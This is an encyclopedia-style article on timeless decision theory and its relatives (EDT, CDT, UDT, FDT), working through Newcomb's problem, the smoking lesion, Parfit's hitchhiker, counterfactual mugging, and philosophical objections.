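# Timeless decision theory and the argument that everyday choices affect the far future through a future superintelligence

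## Newcomb's problem and the two standard rules of choice

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a proposal about how a rational agent should choose. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its own decision computation, wherever that computation runs or someone predicts its result. Some people extended the idea to a future superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more capable than any human in nearly every field. They concluded that ordinary decisions made now bear on how it will act, even though it has no causal effect on those decisions. They had in mind an acausal link, which is a dependence between two choices, or between a choice and a prediction, where neither causes the other.

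Yudkowsky developed TDT to resolve a conflict between two older rules of choice, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). The conflict goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### The two boxes

The Californian physicist William Newcomb thought of the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969 in the paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

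A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The person knows all of this but doesn't know what the opaque box holds. In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right all thousand times so far and has moved on to its next game by the time the person chooses.

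| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students. Nearly all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half were being silly. When Martin Gardner put it to the readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, the readers who wrote in favoured one box by five to two. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

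### Evidential and causal expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both use expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes across the possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state. The two rules differ over which probability to use.

EDT is the rule that one should pick the act that would be the best news about how things are. The weights are ordinary conditional probabilities, the chance of each state S on learning that one does the act A:

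EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice a person makes. Then, counting one dollar as one unit of value:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were not nearly that accurate. With accuracy p, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The first is larger when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, which means p must be above 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general form: if r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

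The definition of "accuracy" matters here. Slate pointed out that an ordinary being could score above 70 percent with Gardner's readers by predicting one box every time. But such a being always fills the opaque box, so a person's choice gives no evidence about the contents, and even an EDT agent would take both boxes. Lewis avoided this problem by averaging the predictor's reliability given that the person takes the thousand and its reliability given that the person declines it. For the being that always predicts one box, those figures are 0 and 100 percent, so the average is 50 percent, just under the threshold.

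CDT is the rule that one should pick the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Robert Stalnaker proposed one way to write it down in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. In place of the probability of S given A, they used the probability that S would obtain if one were to do A, written A > S:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

In Newcomb's problem, the person chooses after the forecast has been made and cannot change it. A CDT agent therefore assigns the same probability, q, to the million being there whether it considers taking one box or both. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q), or $1,000,000q + $1,000. This is $1,000 more for every value of q, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is, even if it is perfect.

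Causal theorists sometimes argue for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, the friend will want the person to take both, since that yields more. The person already knows what this better-informed friend would advise, so they can follow the advice without having such a friend. In a related case from Brian Skyrms, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets as an exercise, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents before the choice unless the person pays $100,000. An EDT agent who saw the contents would take both boxes, because the choice would no longer be evidence about what the opaque box holds. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent therefore pays to stay ignorant. At 99 percent accuracy, the expected value of paying is $890,000, compared with $11,000 for refusing.

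Evidential theorists answer that people who take one box nearly always leave richer. Causal theorists reply that the game simply rewards irrationality.

### The smoking lesion, where EDT seems to fail

In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the false idea that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Philosophers still use this idea as a thought experiment, usually called the smoking lesion. In the textbook's version, smoking brings a pleasure worth 1 and cancer a loss of 10. The chance of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers, and the gene accounts for the entire difference. Smoking therefore has an evidential expected utility of 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining has one of −2, so an EDT agent abstains.

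This looks like a mistake. The person either has the gene or lacks it, and giving up smoking removes only evidence of the gene. In causal decision theory, the chance of cancer is a fixed number c whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is therefore worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so the agent smokes.

Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum because smoking really does cause cancer, which makes it hard to think clearly about the case. In his version, 90 percent of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. A second study finds a gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to get abscesses. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die; among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. (The two studies are not quite consistent, since no mixture of 89 and 8 gives 90,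 but the pattern is clear.) Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but someone who heard that a friend had taken it up would still have reason to worry, because it suggests that the friend has the gene.

EDT has a well-known defence here, the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the person can notice the desire. Once they have taken it into account, they learn nothing more about the gene by acting on it. The chance of cancer is then the same whether they smoke or not, so an EDT agent smokes. But the same reasoning undermines EDT's case for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, Eells argued that an agent who knows the beliefs and desires that led to the forecast learns nothing further from the choice,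 and so takes both boxes. The defence also depends on agents being able to recognise the common cause in themselves. If the predictor knows more about a person's decision-making than the person does, the person may still learn something about the forecast from their choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where CDT seems to fail

Two suspects sit in separate rooms, and each may confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. If each cares only about their own sentence, confessing is better whatever the other does, because it saves one year if the other stays silent and three if the other confesses.

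If the second suspect is an exact copy of the first, reasoning in the same way from the same information, both will make the same choice and serve either one year each or five years each. A CDT agent still confesses, because confessing does not make the copy confess, and both serve five years. An EDT agent stays silent, and both serve one. EDT may also favor silence when the copy is inexact. If the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will choose alike, its expected sentence under EDT is 2.4 years for silence and 4 years for confession. With these prison terms, silence gives the shorter expected sentence once the chance of a match exceeds two thirds. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05 percent in Newcomb's problem only because the payoffs differ.

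Lewis argued that the dilemma and Newcomb's problem are one and the same. He first recast the dilemma in Newcomb's money. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. To turn this into Newcomb's problem one need only replace "the other leaves it" with "someone predicts that I will leave it". He then argued that the replacement changes nothing of importance:

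1. The prediction need not come first. All that matters is that the choice has no effect on it.
2. Nobody need actually predict anything. It is enough that the million depends on some process from which one *could* predict the choice.
3. The best process of that kind is a simulation: put a replica of the person in a replica of the predicament and see what it does.
4. The replica can be imperfect, because the threshold is so low, and the most readily available imperfect replica is another human being in the same position. The other prisoner will do.

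Lewis took the causal side in both cases. He would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, because taking it has no effect on whether he gets the million. But he did not think anyone could dismiss the puzzle as science fiction, since prisoner's dilemmas are, in his words, "deplorably common in real life".

Leslie (1991) drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He imagined a double in the other half of the universe who must do whatever he does. To have a bird killed there, Leslie need only throw a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it guaranteed results just as well as true causation. The term is an early name for what writers on TDT call acausal dependence.

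### Causal graphs and intervention

A causal graph helps keep the two kinds of probability apart. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. *Observing* a variable means learning its value and revising one's beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. Seeing someone smoke, for example, makes the gene more likely. *Intervening* on a variable means setting its value from outside. One deletes the arrows that lead into it, fixes its value, leaves the rest of the graph alone and works out what follows downstream. If an experimenter assigns people to smoke at random, their smoking is no evidence about their genes. EDT agents treat their own acts as observations, and CDT agents treat them as interventions. The Alignment Forum's page *Causal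 decision theories* describes the causal procedure in physical terms, as taking the universe as it stands at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

In these terms, all the cases above contain a fork, a common cause with two effects. The gene causes both the smoking and the cancer. The chooser's state of mind on the day of the forecast causes both the choice and the prediction, which determines the contents of the box. The design that two copies share causes what each of them does. In every case, an EDT agent treats its act as evidence about the common cause, and therefore about the other effect. A CDT agent cuts the link between the common cause and the act, so it doesn't treat the act as evidence about either. This assumes that the act could change while the prediction or the copy's behavior stayed the same.

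Many people want neither policy, because they would chew the gum but also take one box and cooperate with their copy. Nozick, who in 1969 favoured taking both boxes, challenged one-boxers to name the difference between the cases that justifies this. Yudkowsky first answered by considering a decision made before the forecast. Someone who could then irrevocably resolve to take one box would cause the predictor to put in the million, so even a CDT agent would make that resolution. No one has a comparable reason to resolve against chewing gum, since no resolution changes a gene. This difference is real, but it does not show what to do once the forecast has been made. TDT is Yudkowsky's attempt to answer that with a rule under which an agent takes one box, chews the gum and cooperates with the copy.

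Others besides Yudkowsky have been dissatisfied with both rules. Levinstein and Soares (2020) held in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that each faces counterexamples, and they added new ones. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thought that Newcomb cases support CDT but that examples due to Arif Ahmed support EDT, so a new account is needed to get every case right. An EDT agent counts every correlation between an act and the world, while a CDT agent counts only what the act causes. An intermediate case is a copy's choice or a good prediction, which depends on the same reasoning that produces one's own act. A TDT agent counts these links as well as what its act causes, but ignores a correlation that comes only from something like a gene.

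## Choosing single acts and choosing whole policies

A TDT agent first updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then chooses a single output for its decision computation. That output can take effect in many places at once, which is probably why it looks like a policy, a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. People often say that TDT turns every choice into a policy, but this is not quite right, because the agent values the output only in the situations that its observations still allow.

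Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) later had agents choose a whole policy before taking any observation into account. So did one form of functional decision theory (FDT), the 2017 successor to TDT by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A TDT agent does as well as a UDT agent in Parfit's hitchhiker but worse in counterfactual mugging.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The puzzle is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe this version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city, but only if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal there, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

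Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing more to gain from the driver and keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it, because it already knows it is safe and would consider learning that it was $1,000 poorer bad news. Both agents can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, "Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas", for this verdict. Both of the older rules therefore fail here, although the EDT agent got rich in Newcomb's problem.

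It is easy to see what the agent would want from the standpoint of the desert. Suppose the driver is right 99 percent of the time about payers and non-payers alike:

- Someone who will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Someone who won't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Being a payer is better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 percent.

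A TDT agent pays the driver, and Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems his theory solves. The agent pays even after updating on the fact that it is in the city, when a CDT agent would see no reason to. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the TDT agent intervenes on the output of its computation. Its presence in the city is downstream of that output, because it got there through the driver's forecast, which depends on what the computation outputs. So when the agent supposes that the output is "refuse", it must also suppose a different forecast, which would have left it in the desert. It holds fixed only what it has learned about matters upstream of the output, such as the driver's skill.

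### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor that the agent knows to be honest and reliable tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The predictor explains all this, tells the agent that the coin landed heads, and asks for the $100.

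Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. These figures assume a perfect predictor. If the predictor is instead right with probability p about either kind of agent, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying is still better whenever p is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

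A TDT agent refuses to pay. It has updated on the coin toss, which, unlike the ride to the city, does not depend on its computation. The agent therefore treats heads as fixed whatever output it supposes, and paying loses $100. The page on Yudkowsky's theory on the forum LessWrong calls this updating the theory's fundamental mistake, because the agent overlooks what its policy would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This is awkward for a theory meant to remove the need for promises and binding commitments. A TDT agent that heard of the game before the toss would bind itself to pay, then regret it after seeing heads. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that the theory had open problems, and thought that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them.

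Not everyone will agree that refusing is a mistake, since the coin has landed and the agent knows the $10,000 will never arrive. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) discuss a similar case in a way that makes paying look less strange. A predictor has to work out what the agent would do on seeing a certain thing, and an agent that ignores its own observation acts, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing that thing or is only part of the prediction. In the coin case, the "agent" looking at heads might be a simulation whose answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. That is a good reason to pay if the predictor runs detailed simulations, but a much weaker one if it relies on, say, a record of how similar people behaved, because then nobody inside the prediction is looking at a coin. A UDT agent pays either way, provided the prediction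 still depends on what its own reasoning would conclude.

### Updateless decision theory

UDT began as a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai pictured the physical universe as a program that calls S at some point. The output S returns affects how that program runs. It also affects any program that calls a different subroutine logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's model of S.

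The algorithm doesn't know which program describes its universe, so it considers a whole list of them. For each possible output it forms a probability distribution over the ways the programs might run, and it returns the Y with the highest value of:

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a list of execution histories, one for each program. P_Y(E) is the probability of those histories if S returns Y on input X, and U(E) is how much the agent values them. The algorithm uses X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but keeps considering the programs, and the branches of a program, in which it would have seen something else.

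Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If S returns "give $100" on the input "heads", the balance is $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 either way. Giving is therefore better by an average of $4,950, as before, and the AI still counts the tails branch when its input is "heads".

In ordinary cases, an updateless agent gives the same answers as one that updates on evidence. Dai's example was an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The answers with the best average score over every possible order of drawing are the ones a Bayesian would give, such as 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An updateless agent answers differently only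 when its response to one observation affects situations in which it would not have made that observation.

In this first version, S still picked one output for the one input it had received. Dai's February 2010 revision, UDT1.1, instead searches over complete mappings from inputs to outputs. According to Timelines Wiki, Hintze compared this version with EDT, CDT and TDT. Being updateless and choosing whole policies are therefore separate properties, which UDT acquired about six months apart.

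### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defined FDT with a formula close to the one for CDT. In their notation, a CDT agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )

and an FDT agent chooses the act with the highest value of

E( V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **P** is the agent's probability distribution, which covers physical events and also the outputs of mathematical functions, including its own decision function.
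- **G** is a graph of what depends on what, with arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for causes.
- **x** is what the agent has observed.
- **a** is one of the available acts.
- **V** is the utility of the outcome, and **E** is its expected value under P.
- **do(…)** is the intervention, or surgery, on a graph that CDT also uses.
- **"FDT(P, G, x)"**, in quotation marks, is the variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this very procedure on these inputs. (Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters instead.)

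The agent can name the quoted variable without knowing its value, so the self-reference is harmless. Obtaining the graph G is a harder problem. The formula takes G as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for discovering logical dependence from observation.

FDT, like TDT, intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, whereas CDT intervenes on the physical act. A CDT agent also conditions on the observation x, while an FDT agent uses x only to select which variable to set. The LessWrong page on Yudkowsky's theory describes FDT as a general framework that leaves open whether to update on observations. The formula is less neutral, because it does not condition on what the agent saw.

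Yudkowsky and Soares worked through the effect on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees two full boxes. It sets the variable for its output on seeing "full":

- Leave the $1,000: with probability 0.99 the forecast is right and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the box is empty, and the agent takes the $1,000. The expected value is $990,010.
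- Take both boxes: with probability 0.99 the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. With probability 0.01 it gets $1,001,000. The expected value is $11,000.

So it leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes and therefore almost always find one of them empty. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that this puzzle has the same structure as the hitchhiker puzzle, with the full box in place of the ride. They suspected that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to the way each story is told.

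The policy form of FDT leaves x out of the quoted variable. The agent supposes that "FDT(P, G)" outputs each possible policy in turn, picks the one with the highest expected value, and then looks up what it prescribes for x. Yudkowsky and Soares said in two footnotes that they preferred this form, and the only reason they gave was that it makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents. As far as they could tell, it made no difference elsewhere, and they used single acts in the paper to make it easier to follow.

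| Rule | Does it update on the observation first? | What does the agent choose? | Pays the driver? | Pays the $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT | Yes | One act | No | No |
| TDT | Yes | One output | Yes | No |
| UDT (2009), FDT as in the formula | No | One output for the input received | Yes | Yes |
| UDT1.1, policy form of FDT | No | A whole policy | Yes | Yes |

### Is it better to choose policies?

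Soares and Fallenstein gave a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses policies can always pick the policy "do whatever would be best given what I observe", so it can imitate an agent that updates on its observations, but an updating agent can't always imitate one that chooses policies. They concluded that choosing policies does better whenever the two methods disagree.

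This is correct if one scores agents by what they can expect before they observe anything, but whether to score them that way is close to the point in dispute. Someone who has just seen heads can grant that payers do better on average and still ask why that average should guide them now. Simon Burgess and James Joyce, two causal theorists whom Yudkowsky and Soares mention, accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself today against a choice that will be rational tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if it implies that its followers should stop following it as soon as possible. They also argued that more information should never leave a rational agent worse off. EDT agents fail this test because they will pay not to learn what is in the box, which FDT agents have no reason to do.

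These arguments seem strongest in the hitchhiker case, where everyone who pays has been rescued in return. They are weaker in counterfactual mugging, where the person who pays gets nothing, and weaker still in the Bomb case, where FDT recommends an option the agent can see will kill it.

One can also accept choosing by policy without accepting the rest of TDT. In an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposed a policy-based causal decision theory (CDT), in which the agent declines to condition on certain observations but still considers only causal dependence. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an updateless version of CDT would fix only some of CDT's failures. They gave the example of an extortionist who bases his predictions on a copy of the agent's original source code. An agent that considers only causal dependence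 treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own, so it gives in even when it chooses by policy. To refuse, it must also recognise that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

### A thousand numbered volunteers

The policy form of FDT should matter most when several agents run the same procedure but see different things. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, November 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, describes a simple case. In it, 1,000 agents make decisions in the same deterministic way and cannot communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million. Volunteers never get anything, and each agent cares only about its own money.

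If all the agents see exactly the same thing, they all do the same thing. Either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody does and everyone gets nothing, so no sensible rule leads to volunteering.

Suppose each agent now has a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and knows it. The payoffs stay the same, but the agents can act differently from one another. CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer, and everyone still gets nothing. An agent using the policy form of FDT looks for the best mapping from serial numbers to acts. The policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" is worth just under $999,000 on average to an agent that has not yet taken its number into account. The same is true for every other number, so 1,000 policies tie for best.

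FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares defined it has no rule for breaking ties, but loops argued that these agents don't need the theory to supply one. They all run the same deterministic procedure, so they all break a tie the same way. They settle on the same volunteer, who pays $1, and the other 999 get their million. This is better than randomising. If each agent could privately toss a weighted coin, the best plan would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7 percent, which is worth roughly $992,000 to each agent.

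The result depends heavily on the agents being exact copies. Suppose some of them break ties in favour of the lowest number and others in favour of the highest. If number 1 uses the "highest" rule and number 1,000 the "lowest", each expects the other to volunteer, and nobody gets anything. Two agents could both follow the policy form of FDT perfectly and still fail to coordinate, because the theory doesn't specify how to break ties. loops also had to assume that each agent breaks the tie while selecting a policy, before it learns its serial number. Otherwise the numbers could lead the agents to break the tie differently.

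It is less clear what agents using the single-act formula would do. loops was unsure, but thought that they would treat one another's decisions as independent, since each has a different input, and that none would volunteer. It could also be argued that they would all volunteer. The formula doesn't condition on the serial number, so number 7 might reason that it could have been any of the others, and that by volunteering it stands to lose $1 and has a 99.9 percent chance of gaining a million. The other 999 agents could reason the same way. Either way, they miss the best outcome, because an agent that considers one input at a time can't compare complete arrangements of who does what.

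The designated volunteer is in much the same position as someone who has seen the coin land heads. It accepts a loss so that agents with other numbers can benefit, although it doesn't care about them. As loops pointed out, an agent that already knows its number and knows that ties go against it would not want to start following FDT.

### Kant, rule consequentialism and resolute choice

Choosing a policy rather than a single act resembles advice that moral philosophers have long given. Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on a principle that one could at the same time will as a universal law. A person applying his test imagines everyone acting on the principle, whether or not anyone else will. A TDT or FDT agent instead imagines a change only in those whose choices depend on the same computation as its own and in anyone predicting it.

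In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares that shows the difference, an agent must pay $1,000 to get to a voting booth and receives $1,000,000 if it and nine others all vote. Ten FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will vote, though not out of altruism. If the other nine were CDT agents who were sure to stay home, an FDT agent would stay home too, because its decision has no bearing on theirs. A Kantian asking what would happen if everyone stayed home gets the same answer in both cases. How far ordinary people's choices depend on a shared computation is a factual question that the policy form of FDT does not settle. Kant's test is also a test of whether a principle is morally permissible, whereas FDT is a method for pursuing any goal, including a selfish or cruel one.

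Rule consequentialism is closer in form. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Critics have long accused them of "rule worship", or following a rule even where breaking it would plainly do more good. Someone could make the same complaint about paying the $100. But a rule consequentialist evaluates rules by how good the results would be for everyone if most people accepted them, while a UDT agent evaluates policies by its own utility function and what it actually expects other agents to do. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 to a person even if no one else follows it.

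Unlike policy choice, precommitment requires an agent to act in advance to remove or penalise a later option, for example by signing a contract or, for an AI, rewriting its own code. The agent must foresee the problem and act in time. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a CDT agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If the agent can alter itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because the alteration causes the copy to cooperate too. If its first chance comes just after the copying, it leaves itself unaltered and defects, since nothing it does can now affect the copy. Its preferences and the game are the same in both cases. A UDT or FDT agent cooperates either way, without altering itself.

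Resolute choice removes the need for contracts and rewritten code. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can adopt a plan and then carry it out because it adopted it, even if a fresh look at the situation would favour something else. A resolute hitchhiker who sincerely plans in the desert to pay will pay in the city. David Gauthier defended a related view, and Soares and Fallenstein name his 1994 work as a forerunner of choosing by policy. Both philosophers were concerned with agents that had formed an intention earlier, which a UDT agent doesn't need to have done. In Nesov's puzzle, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has no earlier plan to carry out. It still pays, because paying is part of the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

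## Objections to the theory itself

TDT and its successors earn more than the older rules in most of the puzzles above. Their defenders rely heavily on that fact, but critics doubt that it proves much. Critics also doubt that anyone can carry out the reasoning the theory requires, and they have constructed cases in which the theory leads an agent to accept a loss that the agent can plainly see. Most of these critics write about FDT, but much of their criticism also applies to TDT and UDT.

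### Are the people who get rich rational?

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, claims that FDT outperforms CDT in Newcomb's problem and similar dilemmas. This is a new form of an old taunt against two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Lewis used the taunt as the title of a 1981 paper, in which he answered that the riches had been reserved for the irrational.

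To make his answer easier to judge, suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time.

| | Those who find the box full | Those who find it empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead both among people who find a full box and among people who find an empty one. Their average is lower only because so few of them find a full box. The chewing-gum figures follow the same pattern, since chewers survive more often within each genetic group but less often overall. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude from those overall figures that people should avoid gum, so a better average isn't enough to justify one-boxing. A one-boxer has to add that the contents of the box depend on the chooser's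 reasoning, while genes do not. That is a premise of FDT, and someone who rejects it has no reason to treat one-boxers' higher average winnings as support for one-boxing.

Schwarz (2018) made a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he published his objections to a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed for a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" dilemma, meaning one where the agent isn't misinformed and how well it fares depends on nothing but what it does, or would do, when facing that dilemma. Schwarz asked what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. FDT does better than its rivals only if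 dependence is defined in FDT's own terms.

Schwarz granted that an engineer building an agent for a whole lifetime might sometimes want an FDT agent, because other people would treat it differently. But the engineer would first have to know the environment, since FDT would be a poor choice if somebody punished FDT agents and rewarded CDT agents. The engineer could also get many of the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent that cares as much about its copy's prison sentence as its own will stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. With the sentences used earlier, its silence reduces the combined total from 8 years to 2 if the copy is silent, and from 10 to 8 if the copy confesses. This agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thought such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

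Dai described a population in which the taunt works in CDT's favour. Most members use TDT or UDT, a few use CDT, and nobody can tell who uses which. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If 90 percent of the population uses TDT and cooperates, those agents average 1.8 and the CDT agents average 2.8. The TDT agents still have good reason to cooperate, since everyone would get 1 if they all defected. But the CDT agents are richer, and a TDT agent who judges rationality by wealth has to explain why this case doesn't count.

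One could avoid all this by separating rational choices from profitable dispositions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) insisted in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that decision theories concern which choices are wise, and that how to program an AI is a different question. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this wins the argument by definition. The reader has a point, because Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the two questions are separate. But they need an argument for that denial, and the higher average does not provide one.

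In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) tried to settle Newcomb's problem by asking how a predictor could work. One feasible method is to sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and look up how often each group has taken one box. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal argued that the rational choice here is to take both boxes, and used an "impersonal" version of the problem to connect everyday causal decisions to the standard version.

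Newcomb's problem depends on the person choosing not knowing too much about how the prediction is made. Neal discussed a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a philosophy graduate student only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her own choice, so this is no longer Newcomb's problem. To preserve the problem, nothing she knows about herself may change how reliable she thinks the prediction is, whichever choice she makes.

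Neal argued that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the person choosing can't tell whether they are the simulation, whose choice causally affects whether someone fills the box. Under CDT, the person should then take one box. Suppose the person thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that they are the simulation, and cares about what the real participant wins. Taking one box gains an expected $10,000 through the simulation, at an expected cost of $990. On this account, CDT gives sensible answers for both realistic and near-perfect predictors, so neither case requires FDT. The argument assumes that the simulated person cares about somebody else's winnings, and that no method using less computation could be nearly as accurate. It also doesn't justify cooperating in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where Neal thought people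 should defect, as CDT implies.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complained that writers on all sides claim better performance for their decision theories without defining it, and offered a definition. His model treats an agent as one setting of all the background factors that determine what happens to it, with variables for the agent's own picture of the world and the decision theory it follows. A theory's score is the average utility that results from an intervention that makes every agent in a population follow it, as a government might through education. Sjölander proposed "personal decision theory", under which each agent picks the act that is best for that particular agent according to its own model, and showed that this theory gets the highest score under certain assumptions.

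This makes the disagreement easier to state but probably won't end it, because the result depends on when the intervention takes place, and causal and functional decision theorists will choose different times. If a government taught everyone to take one box before the predictor made its forecasts, the predictor would fill the boxes and nearly everyone would be a millionaire. Teaching them after the forecasts would cost each person $1,000.

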